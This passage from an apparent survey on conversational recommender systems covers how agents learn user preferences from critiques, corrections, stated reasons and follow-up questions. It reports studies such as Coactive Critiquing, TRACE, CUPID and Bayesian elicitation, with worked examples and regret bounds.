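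A system can also improve ready-made critiques by taking the user's preferences into account. Chen and Pu's 2010 method groups products by how they compare with the current best match and gives each group a heading, such as cheaper laptops with longer battery life but a slightly slower processor. It favours groups that improve on the features the user cares about and avoids showing groups that are too alike.

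They first tested it on records from 54 people who had composed their own critiques in earlier studies. The method's suggestions matched about 67% of what those people had asked for, compared with roughly a quarter for dynamic critiquing and for FindMe's fixed buttons. In a study with 44 new participants, everyone could compose their own critiques, but one group saw suggestions from the new method and the other saw suggestions from dynamic critiquing. The group using the new method picked a suggestion 2.00 times on average, compared with 1.14 for the other group. It also finished sooner, in 4.07 minutes instead of 5.98, but was no more confident in its choices. The team did not check this time whether participants had found their best product, so the experiment shows that good suggestions save effort but not that they improve decisions.

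### Showing options that provoke a complaint

*Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani et al., 2006) compared two ways of learning a user's preferences, form-filling and example critiquing, and tested two versions of critiquing. It found that critiquing gave almost three times the decision accuracy of form-filling for only slightly more effort.

One possible reason is that people answer with a stand-in when a question doesn't let them state what they want. The decision theorist Ralph Keeney calls such a stand-in a means objective. Suppose the system in the housing example first asks whether the student wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference, but she wants an unfurnished place and knows that apartments often come unfurnished, so she answers "apartment". The system then ranks C or G above D, the studio she would have liked best.

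Critiquing has its own weakness, because users can only react to what they see. If the student asks for a low rent and the system shows her A and B, which are both furnished rooms, she may not think to mention furniture. Pu, Viappiani and Faltings therefore show two kinds of option together in *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions* (2006). Candidates best match what the user has said so far. Suggestions are meant to prompt a new preference. The team chooses them by the look-ahead principle, under which a suggestion should be an option that could become the best if the user stated one more preference.

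With only the rent known, D is a good suggestion. It costs more than A and B but differs from both in type, distance and furnishing, so a preference on any of these could put it ahead of them. E is a poor suggestion because C is just as suitable and cheaper if the student wants an apartment or an unfurnished place, and E is no closer to the university than B. Choosing the most unusual option doesn't work well either, because users tend to dismiss it. In the team's example, the flight that differs most from the cheap ones costs 900 and lands at six in the evening, but the traveller wants to arrive by noon.

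The team tried this in FlatFinder, a website listing real student housing offers. During the winter of 2004–05, 63 active users saw either six candidates, or three candidates and three suggestions. Both groups went through about three cycles, but users who saw suggestions added 1.46 preferences on average, compared with 0.65 for the others.

To measure accuracy, the team then asked 40 students to search with both versions, and afterwards to go through all 100 apartments and name the one they liked best. Those who started without suggestions had found that apartment 45% of the time, and 80% of the time when they searched again with suggestions. Those who started with suggestions had found it 72% of the time, then 67% without them. The rise from 45% to 80% was probably due in part to having a second try. Comparing only the first searches avoids this problem, and students still did much better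 with suggestions (72%) than without them (45%).

Stating more preferences helps explain the gain. Among students who missed their best apartment in the first search, 83% of those who stated more preferences in the second search found it, compared with 45% of the rest. Viappiani, Pu and Faltings (2008) later developed a method that adapts suggestions to each user's behavior.

### Training a recommender to respond to objections

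All these systems depended on a catalogue with a column for each feature. A student could complain about the rent or the distance, but if she turned D down because the street was noisy, the system had nowhere to record that. The Adaptive Place Advisor let people speak, but it had the same limit because it had to translate what they said into the attributes in its database. Viappiani, Faltings and colleagues point out in *Stimulating Preference Expression using Suggestions* (2005) that even when the right column exists, users often can't put what they want into terms the system accepts. A student who can't complain about noise may click "cheaper" just to see something else, and the system will store a preference she doesn't have.

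*Self-Supervised Bot Play for Transcript-Free Conversational Critiquing with Rationales* (Li, Majumder and McAuley, 2024) takes its features from customer reviews instead. Its recommender explains each suggestion with words and short phrases that reviewers often use. It might suggest a novel because it is "epic" and has a "cliffhanger", or a beer because it is "smoky". The user can then object to any of these reasons, so complaints can include "slow" or "creepy", which a bookshop's catalogue would not normally list.

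The recommender represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, or vector. It scores an item by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. A second list, c, has one entry for each phrase, which starts at the number of times the user mentioned that phrase in past reviews. If K is that number, an objection changes the entry as follows:

c ← c − max(K, 1)

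The entry for "slow" falls from 3 to 0 for a reader who has mentioned the word three times, and from 0 to −1 for a reader who has never mentioned it. The system then converts the updated list into a vector of the same kind as the user's, averages the two vectors, and rescores every item.

The recommender still has to learn how far an objection should move its rankings. Few real conversations about books or beer exist to train it on, so the team used self-play. A simple program, the seeker, plays a user whose hidden goal is an item that a real reviewer liked. The recommender suggests an item and gives its reasons. The seeker objects to a reason that reviews of the goal item never mention, choosing the most common one if there are several. This goes on for up to ten turns. Training penalises the recommender for ranking the goal item low and for giving reasons that don't fit. Each turn's penalty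 counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, which rewards finding the item early.

In one of the team's examples, the goal is the novel *Shadow of Night*. The trained model starts by suggesting the *Twilight* series and ranks the goal 94th. It ranks the goal 25th after one round of objections and first after the second. An older model, CE-VAE, keeps suggesting books from one series, and the goal moves only from 76th to 75th. Across the simulated tests, the same models succeeded two to five times as often with self-play as without it. However, the simulated users always objected consistently with their goal, which real people often don't do.

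The team also recruited 64 people from US universities, none of whom had reviewed books for the system before, to look for a book. Half used the self-play model and half used the same model before self-play. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the self-play model 0.78 for adapting to their feedback and the earlier version 0.64. 69% said they would use the self-play model "often" or "always", compared with 41% for the earlier version. Participants had no particular book to find and, unlike Chen and Pu's participants, did not check their choice against the full catalogue, so the study measured how helpful the conversation felt but not whether it led to the best book.

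The list of possible complaints was longer than in a shop's catalogue but still fixed, with 75 phrases each for books and beer and 80 for music. Book reviews contained fewer than two of these phrases on average, compared with more than seven for beer reviews, and self-play helped less for books and music than for beer. A reader who turned down a novel because a friend had just died of the illness it describes would have found no suitable phrase to object to. Li and colleagues left complaints in the user's own words to future work.

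## How can an agent add the user's reason to its model without misreading it?

An agent that accepts complaints in the user's own words has to convert each one into a form it can calculate with. It could store "too far" as a heavier weight on distance, a maximum distance, or a preference for tonight only, and a wrong choice will distort later suggestions. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to treat a reason as provisional at first, then use the user's later responses to decide how much it should count.

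### Learning from a slightly better option

One of these methods grew out of coactive learning, in which the user answers a suggestion with a better option instead of a complaint. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) gives the example of a service that recommends film A to someone who browses the collection and rents film B. Film B corrects the recommendation, but it doesn't have to be the best film for that person, who may have missed a better one while browsing.

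The agent describes each option x by a vector of feature values, φ(x), and scores it with a weighted sum, w·φ(x). It suggests the option with the highest score. When the user replaces x with a better option x̄, the agent moves its weights by the difference between the two:

w ← w + φ(x̄) − φ(x)

If the correction has two more indoor hours than the suggestion, the weight on indoor hours goes up by 2. If both options cost the same, the weight on price does not change.

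How fast the agent learns depends on how much better the corrections are. Shivaswamy and Joachims call a user α-informative if every correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the suggestion and the best option. If the suggestion is worth 4 to the user, the correction 7 and the best option 10, the correction closes half the gap. When a correction falls short of the fraction α, the term ξ records by how much. Regret is the utility of the best option minus the utility of the suggestion, and the average regret over T rounds is at most

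2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ ξₜ

Here w\* is the vector of the user's true weights, ‖w\*‖ is its length, and R is the maximum length of any option's feature vector. If the user always closes the fraction α, the second term disappears, and the upper bound on average regret halves each time the number of corrections quadruples. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

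The square root comes from two facts about the weights. The agent suggested x because it scored highest, so the correction can't have scored higher under the same weights. The weights therefore grow slowly, and their length after T corrections is at most 2R√T. Each correction also adds exactly the utility it gained to w\*·w. This can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so T corrections can gain at most 2R√T‖w\*‖ in total. Each correction closes a fixed fraction of the gap, so the gaps must shrink on average.

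To check whether people's behaviour supplies such corrections, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students who had answered ten questions with Google. They built a corrected ranking for each query by moving every clicked result to the top of the first page, then used relevance judgements from five assessors to compare its quality with the original's. The corrected ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the clicks did not change the ranking. Clicks remained a good guide for students who had unknowingly received the results in reverse order.

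A user who ignores the gym the agent suggested and goes to another has corrected the agent without a conversation. The agent needs a conversation when its model lacks the feature that explains the correction.

### Asking why when the corrections conflict

Coactive learning assumes that the agent already has every feature the user cares about. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) drops this assumption. Its agent starts with a few features and collects corrections as in coactive learning. After each correction, it checks whether any set of weights would rank all the corrections to date above the suggestions they replaced. If none would, the agent takes this as a sign that a feature is missing and asks the user why the latest correction is better. The answer becomes a new feature with a starting weight of zero.

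Suppose an agent plans four hours of sightseeing a day. It can offer a museum plan (three hours indoors, one outdoors) or a park plan (one hour indoors, three outdoors). Its only features are indoor hours and outdoor hours, and both weights start at 0. In winter it suggests the park plan, and the user switches to the museum plan. The switch changes the features by (2, −2), so the weights become (2, −2). When the user returns in summer, the agent suggests the museum plan, and the user switches to the park plan, which changes the features by (−2, 2).

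No weights can explain both corrections, because the winter correction requires a higher weight on indoor hours than on outdoor hours and the summer correction requires the opposite. The agent asks why, and the user says, "I like to be indoors when it's cold and outdoors when it's warm." The agent adds a third feature, the number of hours that suit the weather. In winter the museum plan has three such hours and the park plan has one, and in summer the park plan has three and the museum plan has one. Each correction therefore switches to a plan with two more of these hours.

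| | Indoor hours | Outdoor hours | Hours that suit the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start | 0 | 0 | – |
| Winter correction | +2 | −2 | – |
| Weights after winter | 2 | −2 | – |
| Weights once the user explains | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Summer correction | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Weights after summer | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The final weights, (0, 0, 2), fit both corrections. With the new feature included, the winter difference is (2, −2, 2) and the summer difference is (−2, 2, 2). Each scores 4 under the final weights, so the agent now ranks the user's choice first in both seasons. The updates to the two original weights have cancelled out, because this user has no general preference for being indoors or outdoors.

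The agent took the user's word that the weather mattered, but learned how much it mattered from later corrections. If the reason had been an excuse, those corrections would not have kept favouring plans that suit the weather, and the weight would have stayed small or fallen. But the agent can still misread the reason when it turns it into a feature. If it defined cold weather as December to February, a freezing day in March would bring another correction that the feature couldn't explain. Teso and colleagues leave this step to an interface, such as a form in which the user combines attributes, and assume that it translates the reason correctly.

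The conflict check can also miss a wrong explanation that happens to fit the corrections so far. If the traveller had only visited in winter, weights of (2, −2) would have explained every correction, so the agent would not have asked why, and its first summer suggestion would have been wrong. Careless corrections can also create a conflict that no new feature resolves, and the agent may then ask "why?" after every suggestion. Teso and colleagues did not see this in their experiments. They also tried a more elaborate check that estimated whether a conflict came from noise or from a missing feature, but it brought no improvement.

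### What a missing feature costs

The limit on average regret gains one term, η:

2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ (ξₜ + ηₜ)

In each round, ηₜ is the part of the correction's true gain that comes from features the agent doesn't have yet. The agent can't learn from that part because it updates weights only for the features it has.

In the sightseeing example, suppose the user's true utility is the number of hours that suit the weather. The right plan is worth 3 and the wrong one 1. The winter correction raises utility by 2, and none of that gain comes from the number of indoor or outdoor hours itself, so η is 2 in that round. Once the agent has the weather feature, η is 0. Each correction leads to the best plan, so α is 1, and the missing feature adds 2/T to the limit, which is only 0.1 after 20 days.

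An agent that never asks would do much worse. If the seasons alternated, its weights would switch between (2, −2) and (0, 0). Two plans tie when the weights are (0, 0), and if the agent always broke the tie by choosing the park in winter, it would be wrong every day. Then η would be 2 in every round and the average regret would stay at 2, however many corrections the user made.

Teso and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with 20 simulated users in each. Each user corrected a suggestion by making the smallest change that improved it. When the agent asked why, the user named a feature at random, favoring features that had contributed more to the improvement. Noise in the users' weights occasionally made them err.

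In the first task, which was artificial, each option was a point on a 100 by 100 grid, and each of the 50 features was a rectangle that the user wanted the point to be inside or outside. The coactive critiquing agent started with two features and took 41 rounds to find the best point for the median user, by which time it had about 30. Ordinary coactive learning took 11 rounds when it had all 50 features from the start, but with 80% of them or fewer it never found that point. Coactive critiquing overtook ordinary coactive learning with 80% of the features after 18 rounds, when it had 14 features.

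On this task, the conflict check was also a good way to decide when to ask. Teso and colleagues compared it with asking after every correction and with asking after a random quarter, half or three quarters of them. The check led to better suggestions than asking three quarters of the time, with fewer questions. Its suggestions were slightly worse than those from asking every time.

The second task was to plan ten-stop trips in Trentino, a province in northern Italy, using real data on 10 cities and 15 activities. The agent began with 25 basic features, such as the time spent in each city, and could acquire 92 more, such as the total cost or the time spent travelling. From about round 50, it did as well as coactive learning with 60% of all the features, although it had acquired only about 20 features and the coactive learner had about 75. In the early rounds, the versions that started with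 most of the features did better.

These results show that a few relevant reasons can replace a long list of features. The results depend on users who can always improve a suggestion and name something that contributed to the improvement, and who are willing to do this dozens of times. Teso and colleagues counted the questions but did not measure how tiring they would be for a person.

### How much an explanation can save

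A user may also give a reason without offering a better option. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that never sees how good its suggestions are and learns only from what the user says about them. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about the user, such as "the user enjoys fantasy movies produced in the 21st century", and rules out those that conflict with the feedback. Xu and colleagues compare this check to a unit test in software. A hypothesis that passes is consistent with the feedback so far but may still be wrong.

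One measure of how hard a task is to learn is the length of the longest possible series of suggestions in which each could still reveal something new about what is good, given the feedback on the earlier ones. In one example, the agent has to find a hidden sequence of L steps, each with S possible choices. The last column gives the formula's value, ignoring constant factors, for an evening plan with four parts and ten options for each.

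| What the feedback reveals | Difficulty grows with | Four parts, ten options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole plan is right | Sᴸ | 10,000 |
| Which part is the first to go wrong | S × L | 40 |
| What the user wants for that part instead | L | 4 |
| The whole plan the user wants | a constant | 1 |

A bare "no" belongs in the first row, "the restaurant is wrong" in the second, and "I wanted Thai food" in the third. Xu and colleagues also present an algorithm called HELiX. Its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the difficulty, so its average regret per round falls towards zero as T grows.

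These savings depend on the agent understanding the feedback. The true hypothesis must be among those the agent considers, and on average that hypothesis must fit the feedback at least as well as any other. If the agent regularly took "too far" to be a complaint about price, it could rule out the true hypothesis and keep a false one. The proofs allow for small errors, but they don't cover an agent that consistently misreads its user.

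### Testing a reason before adopting it

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) presents TRACE, an algorithm that treats a stated reason as a guess about what the user requires. TRACE adopts the guess only after suggesting options that meet the supposed requirement and checking that the user doesn't object.

TRACE starts with a list of H possible constraints, such as "from the 1990s" or "comedy". The user has K of them in mind. The agent keeps a set of constraints it has adopted, which is empty at first, and a waiting list of constraints it thinks the user has named. It then works as follows:

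1. Pick a constraint to test, from the waiting list if possible and otherwise at random.
2. Add it provisionally to the adopted set. If no option satisfies them all, drop it and pick another.
3. Suggest an option that satisfies the provisional set, and read the user's reply.
4. If the reply names a requirement, put it on the waiting list.
5. If the reply contradicts the provisional set, drop the constraint under test. If not, repeat steps 3 and 4 until m suggestions have passed, then adopt it.
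6. When the agent runs out of rounds or constraints to test, suggest an option that satisfies everything it has adopted.

Suppose the agent is testing the constraint "from the 1980s" and suggests a film from that decade. The user replies, "I wanted something from the 90s." This contradicts the constraint, so the agent drops it. The user has also stated a requirement, so the agent adds "from the 1990s" to the waiting list and tests it next.

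The agent now suggests a drama from the 1990s, and the user says, "I wanted a comedy." The user didn't object to the decade, so the agent continues the test and adds "comedy" to the waiting list. If the user accepts the decade in all m suggestions, the agent adopts it and then tests comedies from the 1990s.

If the agent had misread "90s" as "50s", it would have suggested a film from the 1950s, the user would have objected, and the agent would have discarded that reading. An agent that added the misread reason to its model at once would have kept suggesting films from the wrong decade. It might not have recovered even if it read the user's next complaint correctly, because no film comes from both the 1950s and the 1990s.

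An agent is less likely to miss a wrong constraint if it tests the constraint with more suggestions. If a wrong constraint provokes an objection with probability q each time, the chance of no objection in m suggestions is (1 − q)ᵐ. When q is 0.5, that chance is 50% for one suggestion, 12.5% for three and about 3% for five.

### Refuting a guess and naming what was missing

The reply "I wanted something from the 90s" rules out the 1980s and names the decade the user wants. Li and colleagues separate these two pieces of information to measure how much each helps. One version of the algorithm, TRACE-F, uses replies only to refute the constraint under test. It rules out the 1980s and then picks another constraint at random. TRACE-I also uses the requirement that the user named.

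For both versions, Li and colleagues prove how many constraints the agent may have to test to meet all the user's requirements with probability 1 − δ:

Refuting only: H × ln(2K/δ)

Refuting and naming: (64/p) × (K + ln(4/δ))

Here p is the chance that the agent can extract a missing requirement from a reply that refutes its guess. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the agent needs about H such replies if it can use them only to rule out guesses, and about K/p if it can also use the requirements they name. If a film service adds a hundred genres that this user doesn't care about, H rises but K/p doesn't.

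The constants matter for short lists, though. With 36 possible constraints, as in the team's film task, the formulas give 173 tests for refuting only and 591 for naming if the user has three requirements, p is 0.8 and δ is 0.05. With the other values unchanged, the guarantee for naming is better only when the list has at least 124 entries.

Both formulas describe the worst case, and in experiments naming helped even when the lists were much shorter. Li and colleagues used a version of Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden colour code, with three positions. As they added colours, the list of possible constraints grew from 9 to 60. With refuting only, the average number of tests rose from 9.1 to 50.8, and success fell from 100% to 74%. With naming, the average rose from 3.9 to 18.1, and success never fell below 99%.

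For the guarantees to hold, the user's requirements must be on the list and stay the same throughout the conversation. The agent must never see a contradiction where there is none, and a wrong constraint must lead to a real contradiction often enough. For naming, the agent must also never extract a requirement that the user doesn't have, and every wrong constraint must be incompatible with the true requirements. This last condition holds for decades, since a film from the 1980s can't be from the 1990s, but not for a constraint such as "under two hours" when the user wants a 1990s comedy of any length, because many films satisfy both.

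### How TRACE did at recommending films

In the film task, RecMovie, a simulated user has requirements for type, period, genre and age rating. In each round, the agent suggests three titles and the user replies with set phrases, such as saying that the recommendations are not from the 80s. Li and colleagues compared TRACE-I with prompting methods that give a language model the same feedback and let it decide what to suggest next. They tested each method on 100 simulated users.

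With a limit of 20 lists of titles, TRACE-I ended with a fully acceptable list for 73% of users, against at most 42% for the prompting methods. With a limit of 60 lists, it succeeded for 86%, against at most 48%. But the prompting methods used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and had to generate titles themselves. TRACE-I didn't call a language model in this task; it parsed the set phrases with fixed rules and chose from the films that satisfied its constraints. The comparison supports tracking constraints explicitly, but it doesn't show how well a much stronger model would do by reading the conversation.

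Testing also takes up a lot of the user's time. In one run, the user wanted television shows about sport from the 1980s. The agent first tested "movie", and the user's reply to the first list mentioned all three requirements. The agent then needed another 45 lists to confirm them, at 15 per requirement, while the user gave the same reply again and again. Shorter tests reduce the burden:

| Lists shown per test | Limit on lists | Success | Average number of lists with feedback |
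|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 65% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 20 | 78% | 13.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 73% | 18.6 |
| 5 | 60 | 86% | 22.1 |

With a limit of 20, three lists per test worked better than five, because longer tests used up the rounds before the agent had covered every requirement. A good user model would also help. When Li and colleagues gave the agent up to two true requirements at the start, success with five lists per test and the same limit rose from 73% to 90%, and the average number of lists fell from 18.6 to 10.1. A real agent's stored beliefs would probably help less, because they could be wrong.

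### What happens when the agent misreads the reason

To test whether testing requirements protects against misread reasons, Li and colleagues replaced some of the requirements the agent had extracted with wrong ones of the same kind, such as the wrong decade. They compared TRACE-I with methods that adopted each requirement immediately. All the methods used the same rules to interpret the replies. TRACE-I used up to 15 lists per test.

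| Share of requirements replaced | TRACE-I | Best method without testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

Even before the researchers corrupted anything, the methods without testing rarely found an acceptable list, although they had collected all the true requirements in 94% of those runs. Li and colleagues blame the false requirements the methods had also adopted.

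Missing reasons did less harm than wrong ones. The share of users who saw at least one acceptable list during the conversation fell from 95% to 93% when the researchers randomly deleted half of the users' replies, and to 87% when they deleted 70%. An agent that isn't sure what a user meant may therefore do better to ignore the reason than to guess.

In the corruption test, however, the agent misread only what the user had asked for. It could discard the false requirements because it still recognised correctly whether a reply contradicted the constraint under test. When Li and colleagues replaced the fixed rules for this check with Qwen3-4B, TRACE-F's success rate fell from 51% to 12%, and to 8% when they told the model to explain its reasoning first.

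The same small model was more useful for suggesting which constraints to test. When it did this and a set of fixed rules checked for contradictions, the share of users who saw an acceptable list rose from 57% to 74%. A bad suggestion wastes a test, but a mistake about contradictions can make the agent adopt a false constraint or drop a true one. An agent with limited resources should therefore use its most reliable method to check whether the user's reply contradicts its guess.

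An agent can also know the user's requirements and still write a plan that fails. In a travel-planning test with 50 requests, TRACE-I adopted all the user's requirements 84% of the time when Qwen3-4B wrote the plans and 86% when the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. But only 16% of Qwen3-4B's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

### Letting a reason influence only the next suggestion

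An agent can also use a reason without storing it as a feature or a constraint. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a system that does this when helping people choose a language model. In each round, the user picks the better of two models' answers to the same prompt and can add a remark, such as "I need a cheap model". CUPID updates its long-term estimate of the user's preferences from the choices. The remark only adds a bonus to the next-round scores of the models that fit it.

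Another language model decides which models fit the remark. In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues set the bonus at 1.3 times the standard deviation of the models' current scores, before any further scaling. A remark can therefore change the order of models with similar scores, but it is unlikely to lift a model that has done very badly.

Their analysis gives the value of a remark in terms of regret. Leaving aside uncertainty about the user's objectives, which adds another term, the regret in one round is at most

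max(0, 2√βₜ σₜ − κₜ)

The term 2√βₜ σₜ is the width of the agent's uncertainty about the model it chose, and κₜ is the bonus for the best model minus the largest bonus for any other model. Suppose the width is 0.6 and the bonus is 0.2. If only the best model gets the bonus, κₜ is 0.2 and the limit falls to 0.4. If the remark misleads the agent and only worse models get the bonus, κₜ is −0.2 and the limit rises to 0.8.

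Every model that fits the remark gets the same bonus, so κₜ is zero when the best model and at least one other fit. A remark such as "cheaper" can be true and still leave the limit at 0.6, because many models are cheap. It may help in practice by ruling out expensive models, but the formula does not include that benefit. Misleading remarks do limited damage in any one round, but the damage adds up if they continue.

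Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of remarks with four types of simulated user, with five runs for each. The users had five to nine hidden objectives and chose among 25 OpenAI models. The system found a suitable model in every run, with or without remarks. For three types, remarks reduced the average number of rounds this took from 4.2 to 2.2, from 1.6 to 1 and from 3.4 to 2.4. For the fourth, the search took two rounds either way, but it cost about 7 cents with remarks and 2 cents without.

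The researchers then tried useless or misleading remarks. The goal was to find the best of 37 models at maths, but the simulated user asked for a model that was bad at maths, repeated the title of the CUPID paper, or typed the alphabet. CUPID still chose models that scored about 79 out of 100, compared with 72 and 59 for two methods that didn't use remarks. When the user instead asked for a good maths model, CUPID scored 100, even though the only results it had for the models were from a general knowledge test.

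CUPID could recover from bad remarks because the user's choices contradicted them. In this test the choices were always right, since the simulated user picked whichever model had the higher maths score. A person might say "I want something cheap" and then pick the better-looking answer without checking the price. Both signals would then be unreliable, and the experiment doesn't show which one the agent should follow.

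A study with 51 people compared CUPID with a method that ignores cost. Participants rated CUPID's final choice better for keeping to the budget in 59% of sessions and worse in 12%. Quality ratings did not reliably differ. Participants could add remarks, but no group used CUPID without them, so the study can't show how much the remarks contributed.

### When a wish is a matter of degree

Reasons such as "too far" and "too expensive" are harder to store as constraints than whether a film comes from the 1990s, because the agent has to choose a limit that the user never gave. Suppose a user rejects a gym 5 kilometres away as too far, and the agent tests a limit of 3 kilometres by suggesting gyms at 1, 2 and 2.5 kilometres. The user doesn't complain about the distance, so the agent adopts the limit. But the user might have been happy with a cheap, quiet gym at 3.5 kilometres.

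TRACE's tests are unlikely to reveal this mistake. During a test, the agent suggests only options within the limit, and few people who are shown a nearby gym would say that the agent could have looked further away. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that if a constraint rules out all the best options, the user will contradict it with at least some minimum probability. They acknowledge that without this assumption, a user who mentions only missing requirements could leave a bad constraint in place.

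Constraints also don't rank the options that satisfy them. Even when TRACE finds all the user's requirements, its guarantee allows a regret as large as the difference in value between the best and worst options that meet them. If the gyms that satisfy every requirement are worth between 0.5 and 0.9 to the user, the agent may suggest the one worth 0.5.

A feature is a better way to represent "too far". In Teso and colleagues' method, a new feature can measure how well an option satisfies the user's reason, not only whether it does. The agent could therefore add a feature for the number of kilometres beyond three. This feature would work like the soft penalties in earlier critiquing systems, except that the agent would learn the size of the penalty from later corrections.

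The agent must still treat a true requirement, such as avoiding peanuts because of an allergy, as a constraint. It can then use weights to rank the remaining dishes.

A user's words often don't show whether a reason is a preference or a constraint. For price and distance, but never for an allergy, the agent can find out by occasionally suggesting something just beyond the supposed limit that is much better in other ways. Suppose a user says a gym five kilometres away is too far, and the agent sets a limit of three. If the user then accepts a much better gym at four, the agent should replace the limit with a weight on distance.

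## Which follow-up question should the agent ask, and when should it stop?

An agent can check what a user's reason means by making another suggestion or by asking about it, and both take the user's time. A question is worth that time only if the answer could lead the agent to suggest something better. Decision theorists call the average improvement the expected value of information.

### What an answer is worth

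Suppose an agent has to choose between two gyms. Gym A is quiet and gym B is cheap. The user cares about either quiet or price, and the agent puts the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Utility if the user cares about quiet (0.6) | Utility if the user cares about price (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Gym B | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should suggest A, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average. If it first asks which matters more, and the user always answers correctly, it can suggest A in the first case and B in the second. That raises the average to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, so the question is worth 9.6 − 6.8 = 2.8.

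The general formula for a question q is

EVOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₓ EU(x | r) − maxₓ EU(x)

Here r is a possible answer, x is an option and EU is expected utility. The first part is the expected utility of the best option after the user answers, averaged over the possible answers. The second part is the expected utility of the best option now.

A question is worth less when the user's answer may be wrong. If the answer is right 80% of the time, the agent will hear "quiet" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. That answer raises the probability that quiet matters to 0.86, and A is then worth 8.86. The agent will hear "price" with probability 0.44, and B is then the better choice, worth 7.36. The average is 0.56 × 8.86 + 0.44 × 7.36 = 8.2, so the question is worth 1.4. At 60% reliability it would be worth nothing, because even after hearing "price" the agent would have no reason to prefer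 B to A.

The agent then compares this value with the utility the user loses by being interrupted. If the user loses 1 point, the question is worth asking if the answer is 80% reliable. If the user loses 2 points, the agent should ask only if it expects a more reliable answer.

A question can also tell the agent a lot about the user and still be worthless, because no answer would change the suggestion. If gym A were worth 10 in the first case and 7 in the second, and gym B were worth 3 and 6, A would be the better suggestion either way, even though a perfect answer would remove all of the agent's uncertainty about what the user cares about.

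*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program built on this idea. The program starts with a probability distribution over people's utilities, estimated from earlier users. It asks the question with the highest value, updates the distribution with Bayes' rule, and repeats until the expected loss from recommending now falls below a threshold. This approach is called Bayesian elicitation.

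They tested the program on utilities that researchers had collected from 51 women considering prenatal tests, which differ in accuracy, timing and risk of miscarriage. Each question offered a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The problem had 108 possible outcomes, but with a loose threshold the program needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a strict threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. The program also tended to ask about choices where one side was clearly more attractive, which are easier to answer. But it took its answers from the stored utilities, so the experiment didn't include the mistakes people make in a live interview.

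### Looking more than one question ahead

Chajewska and colleagues' program calculates the value of each question as if it were the last. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, shows how this can fail, using an example in which the agent has a safe option worth about 0.75 to the user. Six other outcomes can be pictured in a circle. The user loves two that are next to each other, but the agent doesn't know which two. For each neighbouring pair, the agent has an option that leads to one or the other with equal probability. The option that covers both outcomes the user loves is worth about 0.95, while an option that covers only one of them is worth about 0.5.

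A single question can at best narrow the six pairs down to two. The agent's best guess would then be worth about (0.95 + 0.5) / 2 ≈ 0.73, which is less than the safe option. No single answer can change the recommendation, so an agent that looks only one question ahead gives every question a value of zero and recommends the safe option immediately. With a second question, it could have identified the pair and offered something worth 0.95.

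Boutilier's solution is to treat questions and recommendations as moves in one sequence. Leaving out a discount for later rewards, the value of being in a state of belief b is

V(b) = max { maxₓ EU(x | b), max_q [ Σᵣ P(r) V(bᵣ) − c(q) ] }

Here c(q) is the penalty for asking question q, and bᵣ is the agent's belief after answer r. V appears on both sides because part of a question's value comes from the questions that may follow it. The agent stops asking and makes a recommendation when the first term is at least as large as the second.

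Solving this equation is hard because the agent has to calculate the value of every belief it might reach. Boutilier's early program took over three hours to prepare for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, and its approximations were so loose that it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Even looking one step ahead can be slow. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011), an exact search for the best "which of these do you prefer?" question took two weeks with 506 products.

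Open-ended questions are even harder to value. For "Why not?", the agent would need a list of everything the user might say, the probability of each reply, and the best suggestion after each one. No such list exists, so researchers have to simplify the problem. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026), for example, simulates sequences of questions without free-text answers or an unlimited range of information.

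The formula also undervalues open questions when they would help most, because it gives no value to discovering a concern the agent hasn't thought of.

### How language models choose questions

Language models made it practical to ask open questions anyway, because they can write the question and interpret the reply without a list. Much of this work starts from GATE (generative active task elicitation), which Li, Tamkin and colleagues introduced in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). They describe the goal as a trade-off between how much time and effort the user spends and how often the model's later decisions differ from the user's own.

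In GATE, GPT-4 interviewed people in one of three ways: by asking open questions, such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why, by asking yes/no questions, or by making up examples for them to judge. Each of the 388 participants had five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 was scored on how much probability it gave to their actual answers.

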